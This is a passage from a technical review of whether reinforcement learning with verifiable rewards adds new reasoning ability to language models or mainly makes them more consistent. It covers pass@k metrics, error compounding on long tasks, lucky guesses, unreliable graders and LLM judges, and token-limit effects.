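On Reasoning Gym, the best method depends on how often a model must solve a problem for it to count as solved. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model, came first when the threshold was 20% of attempts. KL-Cov, which adds a penalty to keep the model's outputs varied, came first when it was 80%. The percentages of problems solved are consistent with a test of 300 problems. If the test was that size, GRPO led by 12 problems at the lower threshold, and KL-Cov led GRPO by 23 at the higher threshold. On OMEGA, KL-Cov was best on every metric.

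The base model solved 14.94% of the OMEGA problems at least 20% of the time, but only 1.10% at least 80% of the time. Every training method raised both figures, and in most cases the second rose more. Because the first figure rose, some of the gains came from problems that the base model solved less than 20% of the time, though it may still have solved them occasionally. On one OMEGA task, the base model did well when the required success rate was below 1% but much worse when it reached 2.5%, a pattern that lucky guesses could produce.

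### How small gains add up over a long task

Consistency on short tasks can turn into ability on long ones. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.97^50, or 22%. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the longest task that a model completes with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p. The length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so halving a small per-step error rate roughly doubles that length.

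| Success rate per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 97% | 22% | about 23 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes it capable of tasks ten times as long, though on a benchmark of single steps this would look like the last small gain before the ceiling.

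A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. Even with 1,024 attempts, it would almost certainly fail every time. If training then raised the step success rate to 97%, the model would complete the task about once in five attempts. It would be more consistent at each step and have what looks like a new ability on the whole task. Whether a gain counts as ability or consistency therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator scores steps or whole tasks.

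Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to tasks measured by how long they take a person. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task would succeed a quarter of the time on a two-day task. The task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study by the research organisation METR that supplied Ord's data, found a somewhat larger gap, with the length for 80% success between a sixth and a quarter of the length for 50%.

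### Errors that cluster and errors that agents fix

These calculations assume that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Experiments have found exceptions to all three assumptions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had no room to reason before answering, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

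To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Larger size reduced the harm from length but not from errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors. In a separate test, the researchers measured the most additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, these results would imply success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step.

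Errors also cluster in more realistic work. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of steps were wrong when the previous step was wrong, compared with 3.0% when it was right. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so some of this clustering probably reflects difficulty rather than one error causing the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem about observational studies in general. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids it because the researchers chose where to put the errors in the edited records.

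Because errors cluster, the average step success rate is a poor guide to success on long tasks. Suppose the software figures applied to every task and each step depended only on the one before. About 95.2% of steps would be right, and the simple formula would predict that 9% of 50-step runs contain no errors. The actual share would be 22%, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer runs.

The third assumption, that one error ruins the task, is too pessimistic, although models often fail to recover. About 30% of the runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* solved the task after a first mistake. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later corrected 18.74% of its wrong steps on two benchmarks of multi-turn tasks.

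*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple mathematical model to show how much recovery matters. At any point, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing failure at each later step. After 50 steps, 22% of runs are clean if the agent never recovers, compared with 84% if it has a 50% chance of fixing an error at each step. An agent can therefore become much better at long tasks by noticing and fixing its errors, even if it makes them just as often.

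### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in four length groups, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on those of 30 to 120 minutes, then levelled off at 52.1% on the longest. The researchers concluded that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. For example, Qwen3 30B scored 75.8% on short tasks. Assuming that long tasks have four times as many steps, they calculated that it would score 33.0% on them if errors were independent, but it scored 22.2%.

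The same calculation for the other nine models doesn't support the general conclusion. Eight of the ten did better on the long tasks than independent errors would predict. Mistral 24B, for example, scored 62.6% against a prediction of 29.5%. Human working time is also a poor measure of the number of steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took the agent only four to eight actions. As tasks got longer, partial-credit scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document work, compared with a fall from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks.

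In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the suggestion that AI agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and it showed every model's chance of failing in the next minute falling as a task goes on. This predicts more success on tasks longer than the 50% length than a constant rate would, and less on shorter ones. Two curves that fitted the data about equally well differed by a factor of 20 in the task length they gave for 99% success.

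However, a falling curve does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. Nearly all runs that survive 50 steps are on the easier tasks, so the average risk for those runs is 1.1%, although no task has become safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that curves like those fitted to METR's data can't distinguish this mixture from a real decline.

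Repeated runs help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate declines during a task. For several leading models, the results suggested that it rises. The evidence for a rise disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length came from timing people. It also depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task.

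Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step task was exactly the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one. The largest part of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Squaring the 24-step success rate predicts a 48-step rate of about 76%, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the long runs were right throughout. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy on the shared steps. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work.

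The figures of 22% and 61% for a 50-step task are therefore a baseline. A small improvement in step success can still produce a large gain on long tasks, but the size of that gain depends on how errors cluster, how often the agent fixes them and whether longer tasks make each step harder.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing marking

The same arithmetic underlies an older dispute about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

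*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric can create such a jump. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its success rate per digit rises in equal steps from 50% to 65%, 80% and 95%, its score goes from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%. The skill improves steadily, but the score rises slowly at first and then sharply. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, improvement with model size became gradual and predictable, according to Quanta Magazine.

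This explains how a sudden jump can appear without any sudden change in the model. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole sum to be right, and the explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct choice, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Scores still began to improve only after the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all.

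Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly smoothly, apart from an abrupt start at the smallest size that could learn the method at all. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a graph can jump because the next model happens to land in the successful group. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of marking answers right or wrong.

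They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then retrained it from 80 different random starting points on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the models scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The low scorers had not learned to answer in the required format, so the gap between the groups mostly reflected format rather than knowledge of the subjects. All the retrained versions of a model three times the size scored around the guessing level or above.

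## Lucky guesses, weak graders and cut-off answers

Every metric described so far assumes that the grader marks answers correctly. A grader that passes one wrong answer in a hundred hardly changes the score when each problem gets one attempt, but with a thousand attempts per problem it can make a model look able to solve almost anything.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but the grader passes 1% of its wrong attempts at random. The chance of at least one pass is then 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,024.

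Errors that fail correct attempts usually matter less at large k. If the grader fails half of a model's correct attempts at random, a true success rate of 20% looks like 10%, but the model still has a 99.9% chance of at least one pass in 64 attempts. More attempts don't help if a fault fails every correct attempt at a problem, as happens when the limit on answer length is too short for any full solution.

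### Guessing from a short list of answers

On four-option questions, blind guessing gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Every answer in the AIME contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is much less likely to be right, but guessing still gives a pass@1,024 of 64%.

| Possible answers | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 90.0% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
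| 30 | 3.3% | 23.8% | 88.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64.1% |

These figures assume that the guesser picks every answer equally often. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, so their guesses can be right more or less often on a particular problem. *INFUSER* (2026), which compares a trained model with its base model, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves because guessing inflates the scores.

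Dragoi and colleagues found a clear case of lucky guessing in OMEGA, the set of generated mathematics problems. One probability task has only 30 different correct answers across its problems. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model reached a pass@k of 100%, although it solved few of the problems regularly. Cover@τ makes such guessing visible, because a model guessing among 30 answers can't get a problem right in 20% of attempts.

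Guessing can also produce a crossover, the pattern in which a trained model leads its base model at small k and trails it at large k. Suppose neither model can work out 10 of the 30 problems in an AIME-style test. On those ten, the base model spreads its guesses evenly over the 1,000 possible answers, while the trained model repeats the same wrong answer to each problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model should guess about six of the ten correctly, and the trained model none. This adds about 21 percentage points to the base model's score at large k without any correct reasoning.

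One response is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, on the grounds that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to stumble on the right answer. But a small k also hides real abilities. A model that properly solves a problem in 1% of attempts has only a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 32.

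### Checking the reasoning by hand

The more direct way to tell reasoning from luck is to read the solutions, starting with the problems a model rarely gets right, because luck tends to account for more of the correct answers there. Suppose a model gets a problem right by luck once in 1,000 attempts. If it also solves the problem by sound reasoning half the time, about one in 500 of its correct answers is lucky. If it solves the problem by sound reasoning once in 1,000 attempts, about half of its correct answers are lucky.

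Yue and colleagues, whose study found crossovers in many pairs of models, made such checks on problems with success rates above zero but below 5%. They read every solution that reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the 2024 AIME. For AIME, they first tried to remove easily guessed problems by telling a base model to answer without any reasoning and dropping the problems it got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems. They also checked some of the hardest problems in a mathematics test with pictures.

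| Problems with at least one sound solution | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME row leaves out a seventh problem that the base model answered correctly, because its solution skipped steps and the checkers couldn't decide whether it was sound.

These checks are good evidence that luck does not explain all of the base models' rare successes, since a single sound solution shows that a model can sometimes solve a problem. But the samples are too small to show how common lucky answers are on hard contests. By the Clopper-Pearson method, 24 out of 25 is compatible with a true share from 80% to 99.9%, and 5 out of 6 with one from 36% to 99.6%. The samples also can't show which model can solve more of the hardest AIME problems, since the two counts differ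 by one.

Whether reasoning counts as sound also depends on who is marking. One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic slips. The model writes 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024, and 805 for one that comes to 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts the second from the first, and the final answer is right. A lenient marker would pass the solution because its method is valid.

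Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions marked correct from a small Llama model's attempts at GSM8K. The reasoning was sound in all 30 solutions to problems that the model solved at least 75% of the time, and in 11 of 15 solutions to problems that it solved less than 10% of the time. Three of the four unsound solutions were to a single problem with a mistake in its answer key.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning were more common on contest problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step, and found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. The share was also much higher when any correct attempt counted, as in pass@k, than when a scoring model had to pick one attempt. However, the checkers could reject a solution for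 leaving out essential steps, and a model that skips steps hasn't necessarily guessed. The study also didn't test models that write long reasoning before they answer.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

Programs are much harder to guess than numbers. Yue and colleagues treat pass@k on code as reliable because guesswork has almost no chance of passing every unit test. The greater risk is that a nearly correct program passes because the tests miss its bug.

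In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had it invent faulty fixes that still passed the tests, and write more tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

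Some of those rejections are debatable. In one case, 25 fixes failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if a program supplies the password in another form, such as a number. The original request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, didn't mention such passwords. The researchers also used language models to help decide which of the invented fixes were faulty. They loosened new tests that rejected valid alternatives, but any such tests they missed would make the 19.8% too high.

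Other benchmarks seem to have better tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 fixes that passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, but differed from the reference solution. Four, or 1.9%, were wrong. It also cites a 6.5% error rate in a sample of 101 programs that models had written from scratch or completed.

These percentages are shares of the programs that passed, so they depend on the model as well as the tests. Suppose the tests for a problem let through 1% of wrong programs. If a model writes a correct program half the time, about 1% of its passes are false. If it does so 1% of the time, about half of its passes are false. Tests that look reliable in an audit of leading agents can therefore be unreliable for a weak base model with 1,000 attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) checked programs that had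 passed the standard tests of two benchmarks against larger, hidden sets of tests, and concluded that repeated sampling from weaker models gives less reliable programs. False passes could therefore favour a base model over its trained version at large k.

Tests can also be too strict. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests for 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of them at least one correct solution failed. Some of the problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. A model can still pass if one of its attempts happens to match the expected output, so the gain from extra attempts partly reflects luck with the tests.

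Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. A fragile program gets a new chance to pass each time these tests are run. When they removed the affected problems, they got similar results overall.

### Asking a model to judge the reasoning

Reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical for most studies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed CoT-Pass@k, a metric that uses another model to check the solutions. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt succeeds only if the final answer is right and the judging model approves the reasoning. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only the attempts that meet both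 conditions.

A small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, at least two, or all three. They also read some of the rejected solutions. In one, the base model treated a rhombus as a square and put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still got the right answer, 480.

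Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k grew, and in places overtook it. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@k for the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, at every k up to 1,024. They concluded that many of the base model's successes at high k were guesses, and that training had extended what the model could solve by reasoning.

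The other results were weaker. On two easier sets of contest problems, the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. A second pair of models, in which the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, showed no clear gap in mathematics at large k, even on CoT-Pass@k.

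Three votes help only if the judge's mistakes are independent. If it approves flawed solutions 20% of the time at random, requiring three approvals cuts that rate to 0.8%. But if it consistently misses a certain kind of error, three votes are no better than one at catching those errors.

### Testing the judge

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested such judges in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026), using 720 correctly answered solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They kept one clean copy of each solution and made four damaged copies. In the first, they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning. In the second, they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct answer back at the end. In the third, they changed only the final answer. In the fourth, they replaced the correct answer with the same wrong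 number wherever it appeared, so that the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer.

Three judges assessed every copy three times, with the majority deciding. One of them was the judge that Wen and colleagues had used.

| Share of solutions approved | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
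| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Answer changed throughout | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing only a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but approved more of them when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. This suggests that they mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge approved most wrong answers either way. Those approvals can't directly raise a CoT-Pass@k score, which counts only correct answers, but they show how little the judge checked.

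A single altered number is a mild error that a reader might reasonably take for a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps. The solutions were also very long on four of the five benchmarks, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. But the judges also missed the changes on the Portuguese school exams, where the median was 3,700 tokens.

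The researchers also measured how much the judge changes the score. With 64 attempts per problem, pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues had studied. For the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the gap was 4.1 points. With one attempt, the gap was under 3 points for both groups, so the difference came from the answers that repeated sampling added.

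The main judge in this comparison approved 61.6% of the older models' correct answers and 94.8% of the newer models'. The newer models also tended to have dozens of correct attempts at each problem they solved, and a problem counted if the judge approved any one of them. The newer models' solutions may contain fewer errors, or errors that the judges can't detect, and the audit can't distinguish between these possibilities.

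The audit weakens the case Wen and colleagues made from AIME but doesn't refute it. The judges rejected many of the older models' solutions, and mistaking a rhombus for a square is a much cruder error than getting one digit wrong. On newer models, CoT-Pass@k adds little to ordinary pass@k, and a small gap between the two is not evidence of sound reasoning.

### When a model runs out of room

A model has to finish its answer within a token limit. If it reaches the limit first, the grader finds no final answer and marks the attempt wrong, even if the reasoning was correct up to that point.

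Taşaltı and colleagues ran the two Qwen3.5 models on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME with long reasoning switched on. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 84% to 90% of the attempts were cut off. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens, without changing the models, cut this to between 9% and 18%. Pass@1 rose from 10.5% to 75.4% for the smaller model and from 16.2% to 84.5% for the larger one. Pass@64 rose from 40.0% (12 problems) to 96.7% (29 problems).

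The lower limit of 16,384 tokens even made long reasoning look harmful. Switching it on reduced pass@64 from 91.7% to 40.0% on the English problems, but only from 88.3% to 85.0% on a Turkish translation of the same problems, where fewer attempts reached the limit. The scores with reasoning on could therefore wrongly suggest that the models were far better at mathematics in Turkish.

Judging models can also hit a length limit before they finish. One judge, Gemma 4, did so on a third to a half of its assessments of the Qwen3.5 solutions. An unfinished assessment can't count as an approval, so it lowers CoT-Pass@k even if no judge found an error.

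### Answer format and temperature

Graders often look for the final answer in a particular place, such as inside a box, and a base model may not put it there. Yue and colleagues found that base models often gave badly formatted or meaningless responses when the prompt had no worked examples, but produced correctly formatted solutions when given enough attempts.

Format errors can therefore make it look as if training improved a model's mathematics. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts but formats only half of those answers correctly, so its measured success rate is 20%. Training that fixed only the format would double its pass@1 to 40%, but would raise its pass@16 only slightly, from 97.2% to over 99.9%. The model would follow formatting instructions more consistently but would be no better at mathematics.

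Yue and colleagues found that the base model's results fell at temperatures above 1.0, because its text became less coherent, while the trained model's results stayed fairly stable. They chose 0.6 because both models performed well at that setting. But at the same temperature, a trained model usually gives less varied answers than the base model, which puts it at a disadvantage at large k.

To test this, they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. The temperature needed was 0.9 on one set of contest problems. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly at large k but stayed below the base model's, so temperature explained only part of the gap.

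A related setting, top-p, restricts each draw to the most likely tokens. Yue and colleagues set it to 0.95, so the software keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. If every correct solution to a problem needs a discarded token at some point, the model can't solve that problem under this setting, however many attempts it gets.

### Making a comparison fair

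Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, temperature and top-p, and the same token limit, which was 16,384 in most experiments. This rules out many accidental differences, but identical settings can still favour one model. A limit that suits a model with short answers may cut off most of the attempts of a model that reasons at length. A fair comparison of a base model with its trained version needs the following:

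- The same problems, number of attempts, tools and version of the grader, with no multiple-choice questions at large k.
- A token limit high enough that few attempts by either model reach it, with the share that do reported for each.
- The same instructions and the same rule for finding the final answer, with a separate count of attempts that contain no readable answer.
- Several temperatures for each model, so that each can show its best result at both small and large k, and the same top-p.
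- A hand check of passing solutions from both models, concentrated on the problems that they solve least often.

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a model to judge reasoning publish how that model responds to deliberately damaged solutions. They also recommend reporting ordinary pass@k beside the judged score, under more than one token limit and with long reasoning both on and off.

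## Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly raises consistency

The main evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, without teaching it new ones. Several later studies also find that much of the gain comes from better consistency, but they disagree on whether training makes a model lose the ability to solve some problems.

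### The crossover

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other groups had already trained and released RLVR versions of these models. The six benchmarks ranged from the school word problems of GSM8K to the AIME 2024 contest. Models had 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others. Yue and colleagues also compared two pairs of programming models and one pair of models that work with images.

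In mathematics, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind as k increased. The programming and picture problems showed the same pattern.

Success rates on individual problems help explain the crossover. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more Minerva problems nearly every time, and fewer problems had success rates of only 10% or 20%. But the number it never solved also rose.

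A crossover can come from very few problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three problems. One model has a success rate of 0.5 on each, and the other has rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003. The second model has the higher pass@1, 60% compared with 50%, but its pass@256 is only 85%, while the first model's is almost 100%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a general limit on how often two pass@k curves can cross. In this example they cross only once, so the second model stays behind at every k beyond the crossing.

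### Longer training and other algorithms

To see how the effect develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Other problems: pass@1 | Other problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
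| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the other problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Most of the loss in pass@256 on these problems therefore came after step 150, when training was improving pass@1 only slightly.

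Yue and colleagues also trained the model with six algorithms. For each one, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. This gap measures how far the trained model was from reliably solving every problem the base model could solve in 256 attempts. They report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the 821 problems, although the scores in their results table imply a slightly wider range, from 41.0 to 45.3. In either range, better consistency alone could more than double the trained models' scores.

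The same table weakens the claim that base models always score higher at large k. Models trained with three of the six algorithms had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1%, at most 69.7%. On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, all six trained models scored above the base model. These leads are small, and the base model might have overtaken the trained models with more attempts, but some algorithms caused no measurable drop in pass@256.

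Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly. Adding a penalty for straying from the base model lowered it considerably, even though such penalties are meant to preserve the base model's behaviour. The temperature test described earlier showed that less varied output explained only part of the gap.

### Were the solutions already in the base model?

If RLVR only raises consistency, the trained model should solve no problems that its base model can't. Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model lost four and gained one.

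They also tested whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token)),

where P(token) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

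Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and had the base and trained models write 16 solutions to each. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more predictable solutions. The researchers concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

Two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity can also hide a decisive step because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would write the solution at most once in 10,000 attempts.

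Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found evidence that the trained model's solutions differ from the base model's. They trained a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy on new problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it instead on solutions written by its RLVR version, accuracy reached 74.2%, almost the same as the RLVR version's 74.8%. They concluded that RLVR had produced good solutions that the base model did not. However, they had only 256 base-model attempts per problem, so the base model may produce such solutions rarely.

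### The contrast with distillation

Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1 model. The distilled version scored clearly higher at every k. They took this as a sign that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR is limited to those the base model already has.

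Kim, Shrestha and colleagues tested what the teacher's solutions contribute to distillation. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters had a pass@256 of 70.0%, and its base model had 56.7%. The researchers then distilled their own model using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage over the base model disappeared at large k, as it does with RLVR. They argue that distillation widens coverage only when the teacher supplies new knowledge, not just new reasoning patterns.

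The difference could come from new knowledge, but it could also come from the amount of training or the difficulty of the problems. DeepSeek used 800,000 solutions, while the researchers used at most 30,000, and their model saw none of the hardest problems.

### Looking closely at newly solved problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before RLVR and correctly afterwards. In both cases, the model gave one answer per problem with the randomness switched off. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

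The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, so they were not very hard for it. The result shows how misleading a single answer can be, but it provides little evidence about problems with success rates near zero. Even for problems like these, 29 out of 29 is compatible with a true share of about 90%.

Du and colleagues also separated mathematical ability from formatting in another small Qwen model. They marked each answer twice, once requiring the format rewarded in training and once accepting any format. After a short period of RLVR, the share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, a change within the margin of error. Training had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the required format.

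The researchers produced much of this effect without RLVR. They identified internal features that training had strengthened, many linked to line breaks and mathematical notation. Boosting these features in the base model raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers to 19.2%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt also helped. In a separate comparison, worked examples raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that its RLVR version reached without examples. On the harder MATH500 problems, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the RLVR version's 61.4%.

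After 2,000 more steps of training, the share of correct mathematics answers, regardless of format, had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. This gain in accuracy could still have come from solving the same problems more often.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that the choice of prompt can make training appear to increase coverage. With a prompt that suppressed long reasoning, the trained model seemed to solve many more problems than the base model at large k. When both models could reason at length, training raised pass@1 by 7.2 points but changed pass@256 on the harder problems by no more than 0.4 points. Part of the pass@1 gain may have come from finishing more answers within the token limit, since the share cut off fell from 9.6% to 1.6%.

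### Counting problems lost and gained

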